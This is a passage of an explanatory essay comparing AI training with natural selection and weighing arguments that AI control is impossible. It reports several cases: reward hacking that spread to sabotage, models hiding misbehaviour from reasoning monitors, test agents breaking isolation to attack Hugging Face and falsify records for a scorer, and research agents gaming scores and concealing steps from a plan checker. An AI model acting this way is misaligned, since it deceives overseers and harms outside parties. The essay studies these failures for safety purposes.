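Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied and, most surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third remedy, the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

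This probably happened because the model had learned from human writing what cheats are like. People who secretly cheat are often dishonest in other ways, so a model that learns to cheat may also adopt the rest of that character. If the instructions permit cheating, doing it doesn't imply a dishonest character. Similarly, a child who learns to bluff at cards doesn't usually start lying to her parents, because she knows that bluffing is part of the game.

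The model got the same reward for the same kind of cheating, but one sentence of explanation changed what else it learned. Natural selection has no equivalent, because a genome can't process an explanation. The result suggests that developers should consider both how often they reward an action and what that action would mean to a system that has read a great deal about people.

The percentages show that bad behaviour can spread from one narrow habit to others that no one rewarded. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about the tricks and chose tasks on which the tricks would work.

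Punishing the visible signs of cheating can also backfire. Brennan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models whenever their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. A model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, so the training did not favour honesty.

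### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity problems. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

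The agents seem to have been pursuing a passing score. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the instructions require, and OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to cheat and soon found one. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained by cheating. Much of what they did next was an attempt to fool a check that didn't exist. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They would have passed if they had submitted the answers they had already found.

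Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them soon took part. At most about 50 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy. But according to the investigators' report, at least one agent examined what another was doing, judged it malicious and decided not to participate.

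The great majority of the agents in the test never joined the message exchange. This isn't strong evidence of good character, because many may not have discovered the exchange or may have had tasks they could solve without it.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They tried to falsify records to fool the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person who relied on the same records would have been misled too.

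Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit a simple desire for their own success. Several risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In terms of Hamilton's rule, copies of one model have the maximum relatedness (r = 1), and an agent that had almost used up its budget had little to lose. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the agents' training rewarded one copy for another's success, as Muir's method did with hens. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may be enough to explain this behaviour.

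The incident is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of why they were inclined to do it. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators had about 1,300 records to read, many extremely long, and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse them. Most of the activity came from an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and Greenblatt puts its share at roughly 5 per cent.

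The closest evolutionary parallel is an animal that goes to great lengths for a proxy, such as the hungry rat that crosses an electrified grid to explore. Unlike any animal under natural selection, the agents had read a paper describing how they would be judged, and they tried to tamper with the result. Their mistaken beliefs about the scorer came from that paper.

Developers could reduce the temptation by making such wants easy to satisfy honestly. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI system's unintended wants to human hunger, which gives people little reason to steal when they have enough food. A want that is easy to satisfy is not very dangerous unless the best way to satisfy it is to escape the developers' control. In the July test, an agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating. It would have had less reason to cheat if it could have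 earned full marks by showing that the task was impossible. This approach works best for wants that have a limit, as hunger does, and would do little about an agent that always wanted a higher score.

### Correcting known failures

Training can also remove unwanted behaviour, and AI systems can now do some of the research needed to find out how. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and power seeking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small language model, with about 30 minutes of training for each attempt.

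The agents' score depended on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five tests:

improvement = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model's honesty score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, for example, it has gained 0.2 of a possible 0.4, so the improvement is one half. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n improvements together and takes the nth root. Improvements of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three tests have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of only 0.43, so a method that achieves 0.6 on all three scores higher. The agents therefore couldn't do well by fixing the behaviour in one kind of situation and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

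For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

When the agents improved a model on only one test, the improvement did not carry over well to others. This fits the coin experiment, where agents learned to find the coin by training on varied levels. An animal breeder can similarly test for the same trait in several situations, but natural selection includes no extra tests of whether a trait is robust.

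Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, though, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

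An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released model on the ten failures. Chen and colleagues warn that the result is weak evidence about alignment as a whole, because they measured only those ten failures.

These results are good evidence that developers can correct a failure once they know how to measure it. They are weaker evidence that developers can correct failures nobody has thought to test for, or failures in a system that recognises the tests. In MacDiarmid's experiment, the model passed the conversational tests but kept misbehaving elsewhere, so a research agent with only those tests would have reported success.

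The research agents also did some reward hacking. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 per cent, or about 38, in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others wrote training examples to imitate the tests, or hid a rule-breaking step from the program that checked their plans.

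## What the cases share and where they differ

Like the hens that pecked their cage-mates, the research agents that resubmitted unchanged work, hoping for a better score by chance, did well by a criterion that left something out. A table of all six cases shows how far such similarities go.

| Case | Who sets the criterion | How often feedback comes | What the feedback changes | Can the mind represent the goal? | How far conditions changed afterwards | Can anyone correct failures? | How well behaviour matched the criterion |
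|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger and pleasure | Nobody | Once a generation | The genome | Only in people | Little for most wild animals, a lot for people | No, though selection may over many generations | Well, until sweets and beer bottles |
| Contraception | Nobody | Once a generation | The genome | Yes, but only recently | A great deal | No, though selection may over many generations | Enough to keep numbers up, far below what is possible |
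| Care for children | Nobody | Once a generation | The genome | Yes | A great deal | Partly, through upbringing and law | Well in most families, with many failures |
| Foxes and hens | The breeder | Once a generation | The genome | No | Very little | Yes, by choosing other parents | Closely, even when the criterion was a poor one |
| Human culture | People, who judge one another's ideas | Daily | Minds, and the ideas they pass on | Yes | Enormously | Partly, through argument and experiment | Abilities soared while the link to fitness loosened |
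| AI systems | The developers | Many times in one training run | The network itself | Yes in language models, probably not in small game-playing agents | From one moved coin to access to real computers | Often, if someone notices | Closely in training, less reliably outside it |

The six rows are not independent results, because hunger, contraception and care for children all come from natural selection, and the examples come largely from one species. Counting them separately counts much of the same evidence three times. Writers also did not pick the cases at random, since contraception is famous for looking like a failure and parental love for looking like a success.

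Some entries in the last column also depend on the standard used to judge them. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but deny that they care about genes as such. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that propagating genes amounts to passing on traits, so people who want to pass on their traits are partly aligned with fitness.

### What recurs

In nearly every case, the process produced the behaviour it had rewarded, in the conditions where it had rewarded it. The tame foxes were friendly to people but snarled at each other, because breeders tested only how they behaved towards people. Proxies worked only while they stayed linked to the goal. A taste for sweetness worked until factories made sweets, the desire for sex until the pill, and a game-playing agent's habit of running right until researchers moved the coin. Animals and machines also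 met badly chosen criteria as readily as good ones. Breeding from the hens that laid the most eggs favoured hens that pecked others, and rewarding a language model for playfulness led it to talk about goblins. Human culture fits this pattern less well, because people argue about their criteria and sometimes change them.

Frequent feedback did not guarantee a good match. The agents that ran past the coin had received feedback far more often than any line of foxes, yet the foxes look like the greater success. One reason is that the foxes had an easier test, because nobody changed their surroundings much after selecting them, whereas the researchers moved the coin to see what the agents would do.

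Dogs have had a harder test than the foxes. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that dogs have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, that they release oxytocin when they see a human face, and that many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. They behave this way in flats and city streets, where wolves never lived. But breeders kept selecting throughout, so dogs are better evidence that continued correction works than of how animals cope with change once selection has stopped.

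### When selection behaves like gradient descent

Some defenders of the analogy say that natural selection and gradient descent are mathematically equivalent. Picture fitness as the height of a landscape, with every possible genome as a point on the map. Natural selection then moves, on average, straight up the steepest slope if six conditions hold:

1. Each genome has a fixed score, whatever the surroundings and whatever its rivals are like.
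2. A genome is a list of numbers of fixed length, and each number can change by any amount.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are tiny.
5. The population is one parent with two offspring, one of which becomes the next parent. The one with the higher score is more likely to do so.
6. Lineages never exchange genes.

To see why, suppose one offspring is an exact copy of its parent and the other carries a mutation. Over a tiny distance the landscape is nearly a tilted plane, so a mutation changes the score only as far as it points uphill or downhill. Sideways mutations don't affect which offspring wins, and they cancel out because left and right are equally likely. Uphill mutations win more often than downhill ones, so the average step points straight uphill, just as a gradient descent step points straight down the slope of the loss.

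Real populations don't meet the last two conditions. But a similar argument works for a large population that exchanges genes freely, provided that every mutation eventually spreads to all its members or dies out.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a closely related result for neural networks. In their procedure, a computer adds a small random number to every weight. It keeps the change if the loss falls, and sometimes even if the loss rises. The average movement per mutation is

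−(βσ²/2) ∇L

where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly the procedure rejects changes for the worse. This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

Evolution matches gradient descent only on average, because the random part of each mutation is much larger than the steady part. With σ = 0.01 and β = 1, a weight whose slope is 3 moves by an average of 0.00015 per mutation, while the random change is about 0.01, or 67 times as large. The steady movement overtakes the accumulated noise only after about 4,400 mutations. Whitelam and colleagues therefore compared gradient descent with the average of 1,000 separate evolutionary runs when they trained a network of 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave.

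### How exact the equivalence is

Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, so it moves ten times as far where the slope is ten times as steep. Selection does not have to scale its steps this way. If the procedure of Whitelam and colleagues rejects every change for the worse, the average step is about 0.4σ whatever the slope. Defenders of the equivalence answer that popular training methods such as Adam also rescale their steps. But developers invented those methods because the differences matter, and if we ignore them, almost any method that finds its way downhill step by step counts as equivalent to any other.

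The noise is different too. Developers estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples, which is why they call the usual method stochastic gradient descent. Suppose two weights both help a network with French, and neither has any slope on average over the whole training text. Batches with a lot of French push both weights up and batches with little push both down, so the weights drift together. Random mutation would raise one and lower the other as often as it moved both in the same direction. Natural selection can also link changes, since a run of hard winters favours both thick fur and large fat stores, but that goes beyond the six conditions.

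A real population can also split into species. On a landscape with many ridges, a population that starts in one place is likely to spread along several of them, whereas an ordinary training run has one network in one place. The version of the argument with free mixing assumes that the population doesn't split. Fitness also changes as the population changes. When females are scarce, genes for having daughters spread, but they lose their advantage once females are common, so neither they nor genes for having sons take over permanently.

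Whether the differences between evolution and AI training matter depends on the conclusion. Selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, whatever the size of the steps. Predictions about which goals a network will learn are more sensitive to these differences, because different training methods are known to find different solutions to the same problem.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits both processes and many others into one formula:

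Δθ = M f + b + ξ

θ stands for a population's average traits or a network's weights, and f is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or weight. b covers momentum and other changes that don't come directly from the current slope, and ξ is noise. M rescales the slope, and in natural selection it describes how much the traits vary and how much they vary together.

Suppose a farmer breeds from the heaviest hens, and heavy hens tend to lay large eggs. Both traits are fully inherited, each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.3. If the slope is 0.5 for body weight and zero for egg size, body weight rises by 0.5 in a generation and egg size rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, although the farmer did not select for it. In plain gradient descent, by contrast, M only sets the size of the step, so a network weight whose slope is zero does not change.

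Natural processes set M in a wild population, whereas developers choose it in AI training. Frank says his formula divides change into parts and is not an empirical hypothesis. It would describe a training run equally well whether the resulting system was trustworthy or treacherous.

### Why a genome is not like a network's weights

Even if all six conditions held exactly, selection would follow a gradient over genomes, whereas the mutations Whitelam and colleagues studied change the weights directly.

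In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) wrote that natural selection searches over the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, which engineers pick. Byrnes agreed in his reply, but noted that some psychologists, including Steven Pinker, give lifetime learning a much smaller role. If they are right, the genome contains more of the finished mind and is a little more like a set of weights. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards this view, which would explain part of their disagreement with him.

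In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman instead compares training to evolution, and learning to what a trained model does with the examples in a user's prompt. He accepts that calculating the gradient directly is vastly more efficient than natural selection. His comparison suits a model that picks up a new task from a few examples. It fits a language model's knowledge of chemistry less well, because most of that knowledge is in the weights before anyone types a prompt, and animals don't inherit knowledge of that kind through their genomes.

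The human genome is also much smaller than a large language model. Yudkowsky and Soares put the genome at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times as much as the genome.

### The differences Yudkowsky and Soares accept

Yudkowsky and Soares list many of these differences themselves in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Early humans had to find mates and allies in small groups, while language models learn to predict human text and solve problems they are given. Natural selection also stored far less information in a thousand generations than gradient descent can learn from a thousand batches of text.

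Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a limit on how many steps a language model can take one after another. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four such steps in each, so it can take roughly 500 steps per token. They offered this limit as a "wild guess" about why the models of 2024 seemed shallow, and noted in August 2025 that newer ones seemed less so. Models that write out long chains of reasoning largely avoid the limit.

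Yudkowsky and Soares think the differences between evolution and gradient descent mostly make matters worse. They argue that early humans benefited from looking like good friends. A full guide to when and to whom to lie would not fit into a few genes, so genes that made people really care about their friends were a simpler way to the same result. Gradient descent has room to encode the full guide and favours simple solutions less strongly, so a system could learn to sound friendly in a million situations without really caring about anyone.

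*Human Values Are Contingent*, also from the supplement, makes a similar argument about empathy. Early humans could predict one another by using their own brains as a template, because all human brains work in much the same way. Imagining another person's experience also affects our own feelings, so we wince when someone drops a rock on their toe. An AI system doesn't start with anything like a human brain, so it has to learn to predict people from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without any blood.

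Raising AI systems in a simulated tribe would probably not help give them human values. Evolution itself would probably not produce human values again if it started over from something like a jellyfish, and biologists have very likely missed at least one of the causes of those values. Lions are also social animals that evolved by natural selection, and they routinely kill other lions' cubs. Even among people, values vary far more than an engineer would accept in a product that had to behave reliably.

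The argument about contraception relies on evolution resembling AI training closely enough for its failure to be a warning, while the argument about kindness relies on the two differing so much that evolution's success offers little comfort. Both arguments can be right, but each weakens the other, since a difference large enough to keep kindness from carrying over might also keep the failure from carrying over. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to expect trouble that doesn't rely on the resemblance. Their reason is that many motives can earn the same score in training, and only a few of them are what the developers want.

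The evidence from AI systems on the honesty argument is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that training readily stores a million separate patterns. If so, a model that learned to cheat on coding tests could have stayed honest elsewhere, but Anthropic's model became dishonest in other settings too. After ordinary safety training, the same model behaved well in conversation but badly on longer tasks, which fits the patchwork that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

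The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* says that the differences exist but don't affect the lesson. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to the book, states that lesson in general terms, as the claim that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. The cases support this only in part. What our ancestors wanted is a good guide to what people in modern cities want, but not to how those wants affected the birth rate once the pill arrived.

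### Which way the differences point

Developers have several advantages over natural selection. They choose both the environment and the reward. Moving the coin in a few levels was enough to change what most agents learned. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* observes that a child's brain may reward lying or bullying, and that parents can't switch that reward off. A developer can remove a reward like this from training once somebody notices it.

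Developers can also state the goal in words to a system that understands them. The same post gives the example of a distressed user who expresses an irrational belief. A well-trained model recognises the situation and gently questions the belief. When such training fails, the model usually agrees with the belief, because its developers also rewarded it for being pleasant to talk to. In both cases the model understands what is wrong with the belief, but its response depends on what was rewarded in training.

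Perhaps the greatest advantage is that developers can run the process again and count how often it goes wrong. Suppose that some training method gives a system an unwanted goal in one run out of five. If developers run it ten times and can recognise the fault, the chance that they miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. (Full-size training runs cost too much to repeat like this, so developers mostly repeat small ones.)

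The differences that put developers at a disadvantage make this calculation unreliable, since a system may fool its graders, or behave well only because it detects that it is in training.

| Share of faulty systems that the tests catch | Chance that ten runs reveal no fault |
|---|---|
| All | 11% |
| Half | 35% |
| One in 20 | 90% |

A missed fault also does more harm than it would in an animal, because every copy of the system has it.

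Direct control over every weight is harder to classify as an advantage or a disadvantage, because developers who use it to remove a habit may remove it only in the situations they test. The advantages are generally greatest for faults that people have thought of and can measure, such as the ten that Claude-based research agents reduced. The disadvantages grow as systems get better at working out how people judge them.

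### Which questions the analogy can still answer

Evolution and the training of neural networks have some features in common. Species adapted to one habitat often do badly in another, and networks often fail on data unlike their training data. Fish in dark caves lose their eyes over many generations, and networks trained on a new task tend to lose skill at an old one. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria usually lose out to non-resistant bacteria where there are no antibiotics, and networks trained to resist misleading inputs often do slightly worse on normal ones.

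These parallels are real, but they are easy to find once the facts about networks are known. An analogy is more trustworthy if it helps someone predict a fact before it is known. The brain analogy has a better record, since the layout of the visual system inspired a design that image-recognition networks used for decades. For most practical questions about AI training, researchers can now learn more from an experiment than from either analogy.

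| Question | What evolution suggests | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can training for one goal produce a system that pursues another? | Yes | The agents that ran past the coin |
| How often does this happen? | Nothing definite | Repeated training runs |
| Does more varied training help? | Very little | Moved coins and more varied safety training |
| Does one bad habit lead to others? | Very little | Anthropic's experiment on cheating |
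| What will systems far more capable than people do? | A weak hint | None that is direct |

An analogy may be of little help with the fourth question. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that people's personalities don't usually change as drastically after a few rewards as language models' can. Someone reasoning from evolution or childhood would probably not have expected a model that learned to cheat on coding tests to start sabotaging safety research.

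*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that the book's central thesis rests on an analogy and not on evidence. That criticism is fair for the first four questions, where evidence exists. It is weaker for the last one, because nobody can yet experiment on a system far more capable than people. Humans are the only known case of minds whose abilities greatly outgrew the conditions that shaped their motives. This single case is some evidence, but a forecaster who relies on it also has to say which differences between a genome and a network would change the result.

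## Why the lack of an impossibility proof does not show feasibility

Nobody can yet experiment on an AI system far more capable than people, so arguments about whether such a system could be safe often turn to what has been proved. Nobody has proved that a safe one is impossible, but this is less encouraging than it sounds because of what "possible" means.

### Four claims

Someone who says that safe advanced AI is possible may be making any of four claims:

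1. It is logically possible. The idea contains no contradiction, unlike "the largest prime number".
2. It is physically possible. Some arrangement of matter would be a safe advanced AI system without breaking any law of nature.
3. It is reachable by present training methods. Gradient descent, with the data and tests that developers have, can produce such a system fairly reliably.
4. It is likely to be reached in time. The people building AI will make a safe system before anyone makes a disastrous one.

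Something can be possible in one sense but not in another. A machine that does useful work for ever without fuel is logically possible but physically impossible. A crewed landing on Mars is physically possible, but that doesn't make it likely next year. Developers might also fail to make AI systems safe with present methods and still succeed in time with new ones.

A trustworthy surgeon shows that it is logically and physically possible for a capable mind to care about the people in its power, at least when it has about human ability and colleagues check its work. If a computer simulated her brain at 1,000 times normal speed, the simulation would start with her values and be far more capable than any person. But it would live through 1,000 years for each year outside, with powers nobody has ever had, and we don't know whether her values would last.

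The surgeon is much weaker evidence about present training methods, because her values came from her genome and childhood rather than from gradient descent. Baldi and Segerie's hope that developers can do at least as well as evolution needs evidence from AI systems themselves. Those systems mostly do what users ask, but some attacked Hugging Face.

Evolution provides no evidence about timing. Natural selection had no deadline, most species have died out, and we can observe only the lineages that survived.

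### The case for impossibility

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that AI safety researchers haven't checked whether their problem is solvable, as computer scientists normally do before investing in a solution. Safety researchers assume that people can control highly capable machines, but he found no proof or even rigorous argument that they can. He concludes that people can't fully control advanced AI, and that the best they can hope for is AI that is safer but never completely safe.

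He uses "control" to mean more than obedience. A self-driving car that stops at once in the middle of a motorway because a passenger told it to has obeyed without keeping anyone safe. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that could control it would also work on anything weaker.

Even if nobody can control the most capable system imaginable, people may still be able to control lesser ones. Yampolskiy himself considers a program that plays noughts and crosses fully controllable and safe. He expects that people will eventually have to face the hardest case, but this is a prediction about what they will choose to build.

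Remmelt Ellen, in *The Control Problem*, suggests that safe AI of human-level generality may be "the perpetual motion machine of our time". He describes control as a loop in which a system detects what is happening, models it, simulates what will follow, compares the result with what it should be and corrects the difference. Each step has limits; for example, sensors miss things, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. Control is therefore always incomplete, and Ellen asks whether as much control is possible as is necessary.

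Ellen's main reason for expecting disaster is evolutionary. He argues that if machines run all the mines, factories and power stations needed to make their own spare parts, components whose side effects happen to help produce more such components will become more common, whatever goals anyone gave the machines. Hardware and human bodies need different conditions (chip-making, for example, involves temperatures above 1,400 °C), so Ellen thinks the planet would gradually drift out of the range in which people can live.

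Ellen gives no formal proof, and the weak point of his argument is how much control is necessary. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without tracking individual air molecules. Ellen would need to show that keeping people alive takes more control than any system could have, and a list of limits doesn't show that. His argument also concerns machinery that can maintain itself without people, so it doesn't cover AI that still depends on human engineers.

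His practical suggestion is easier to accept. Funders have spent tens of millions of dollars on research that assumes a solution exists, and he asks whether they should spend a few million to find out if one does.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Others who argue for impossibility start from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953. Take any property that concerns what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to alignment, on the grounds that safety depends on what a system does. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the more everyday example of whether an AI agent stays within its refund limit.

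To see why no perfect test exists, suppose a company had one that could tell whether any given program would ever pay a refund of more than £100. An engineer takes another program, P, that can't access the payment system, and writes a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, pays a refund of £101. The new program pays the refund only if P finishes, so testing it would show whether P ever finishes. She could do the same with any P.

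But Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. If one existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted. The company's perfect test therefore can't exist either.

The company can still write a refund program that it can verify. If the program can pay only through a step that blocks any sum above £100, an engineer can check that step. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, so a computer can check what a program does in all of them. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a post that takes seriously the possibility that alignment can't be done, concedes that people build reliable calculators even though no general test can determine whether a program will behave like one.

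The post argues that researchers must then show that their system will not run arbitrary programs while working. Many AI agents already write and run code. Developers can still put such an agent behind a simple gate, like the step that refuses large refunds, and verify the gate instead of the agent. That works for limits a programmer can write down exactly, but nobody knows how to build a gate that lets through only good medical advice.

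Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model that reads a limited amount of text, because someone could in principle try every input. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens each, far too many to try. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that for a common type of neural network, every known method of checking even simple properties can take exponentially longer as the network grows. He grants that such results describe the worst case and that people may be able to verify restricted systems, but he thinks the worst case is the right one to consider for a general guarantee.

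A system can also be safe without anyone being able to prove it. No one can prove that a particular guide dog will never bite its owner, yet most guide dogs never do. But this wouldn't reassure developers much if they couldn't tell which systems were safe.

### Two senses of "impossible"

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's reply, written years earlier, to people who called friendly AI impossible. Their claim covers every possible mind and every process that could produce one, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky pointed out that these minds include humans, "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer".

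He also noticed that people use "impossible" in two senses. It can mean that someone has a mathematical proof from stated assumptions, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." He said that he had only ever used it in the latter sense. (He had not always been so careful to explain this. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, quotes a young Yudkowsky as saying, "You can't prove an AI correct. It's impossible!")

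The existence of nice people shows that a mind can be friendly, but it doesn't refute Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can guarantee control over a mind far more capable than our own. Nobody controls nice people or can guarantee that they will be nice.

Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would get round to solving it in time. When he published a long list of reasons for pessimism in 2022, he still said that he meant failure in practice, on the first critical try, and not the much stronger claim that success was impossible in principle. An optimist who cites kind people as evidence that the problem can be solved is therefore arguing for something Yudkowsky already accepts.

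### What a missing proof is worth

The lack of a proof that safe AI is impossible does not show that developers can build it, nor does the lack of a proof that it is possible show that they can't. A missing proof is evidence only to the extent that we would expect someone to have found it by now.

Suppose an investor starts with even odds that the task is feasible. If it is feasible, no valid proof of impossibility exists, so the proof is certain to be missing. If it isn't feasible, suppose there is still a 90 per cent chance that nobody would have found a proof yet. Bayes' rule then gives

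P(feasible | no proof) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

The lack of a proof raises her estimate from 50 to about 53 per cent. The next table shows how much this increase depends on the 90 per cent figure.

| Chance that a proof would still be missing if the task were infeasible | Her estimate that it is feasible |
|---|---|
| 99% | 50.3% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% |

The bottom row would suit a precisely defined problem that mathematicians had worked on for centuries. Researchers don't agree on a definition of safe AI, so one of the top two rows seems more realistic. For the claim about timing, the right figure is probably above 99 per cent, because nobody proves theorems about whether companies will finish their safety work before a disaster.

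The investor should treat the lack of a feasibility proof the same way. Nobody has built the system, so even if the task is feasible, there might be a 95 per cent chance that nobody would have shown it yet. This brings her estimate down from 53 to 51 per cent, almost where she started.

By 1800, inventors had been trying for centuries to build flying machines and perpetual-motion machines, and nobody could prove that either was impossible. Physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s, which ruled out machines that do work without a source of energy. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, two years after the astronomer Simon Newcomb had argued that a flying machine able to carry a man would require some new metal or new force.

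People in 1800 couldn't tell the two problems apart by the lack of proofs, but they could by looking at nature. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, whereas nothing in nature works for ever without a source of energy. Kind people provide similar evidence about AI, which is a real point against Ellen's comparison. But birds had been flying for more than 100 million years before anyone built a light enough engine, so their flight didn't indicate when people would build a flying machine.

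### When rare errors are too many

In 1800, early progress towards a perpetual motion machine did not show that one could be built. Each better-oiled wheel turned for longer than the last, and its inventor could easily believe he was getting close to one that would never stop. Partial success at making AI safe can mislead in a similar way if the remaining errors are few but important.

Suppose an AI system makes one error in 100,000 decisions, which is better than most people manage at most jobs. If its copies make a billion decisions, they will make about 10,000 errors. The consequences depend on how many of those errors cause irreversible harm.

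| Share of errors that do irreversible harm | Expected number in a billion decisions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Yampolskiy writes that where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Judging by the table, this seems too strong, since going from the middle row to the bottom one prevents most of the danger. But few people would board an aeroplane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing.

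The table treats errors as independent accidents. Großmann warns that a single failure can also spread if AI systems copy themselves. A system that misbehaved only when it expected to get away with it would have a very low error rate for most of its use and then cause harm at an especially bad time.

### Who should have to prove what

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. It had no proof that they were impossible, but it had seen enough failures to leave the burden of proof with the inventors. Similarly, medicines regulators keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe enough, and are not expected to prove that it is harmful.

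The case for putting the burden of proof on AI developers is strongest where mistakes are irreversible. As Ellen says, people can't test whether an AI system causes extinction and then try again. Developers also decide what to build, profit from it and know most about it. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* adds that if we don't know what a system is trying to achieve, it is rational to err on the side of caution.

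People who think an irreversible disaster very unlikely could still favour delaying an AI system, because the disaster could do far more harm than the delay. Suppose that a one-year delay loses one unit of benefit, such as when patients receive treatments a year later, and that a disaster would lose 1,000 units. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points.

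But the calculation also contains the best argument against waiting. If one careful company waits while its rivals carry on, the chance of disaster may not fall, and everyone still loses the benefit. Demanding proof of safety would also stop development permanently, since no one can provide it. One reader of *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* said that most alignment researchers had given up on such guarantees long ago. Ellen would accept a permanent stop, but people whom a safe system could have cured might not.

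It seems reasonable to make developers show that the risk is acceptably low, without asking for certainty. Competition between developers is a reason to apply this rule to all of them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed common standards under which each company would show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of ability. They argue that this would keep careful companies from falling behind. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would measure ability partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check.

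### Safety cases

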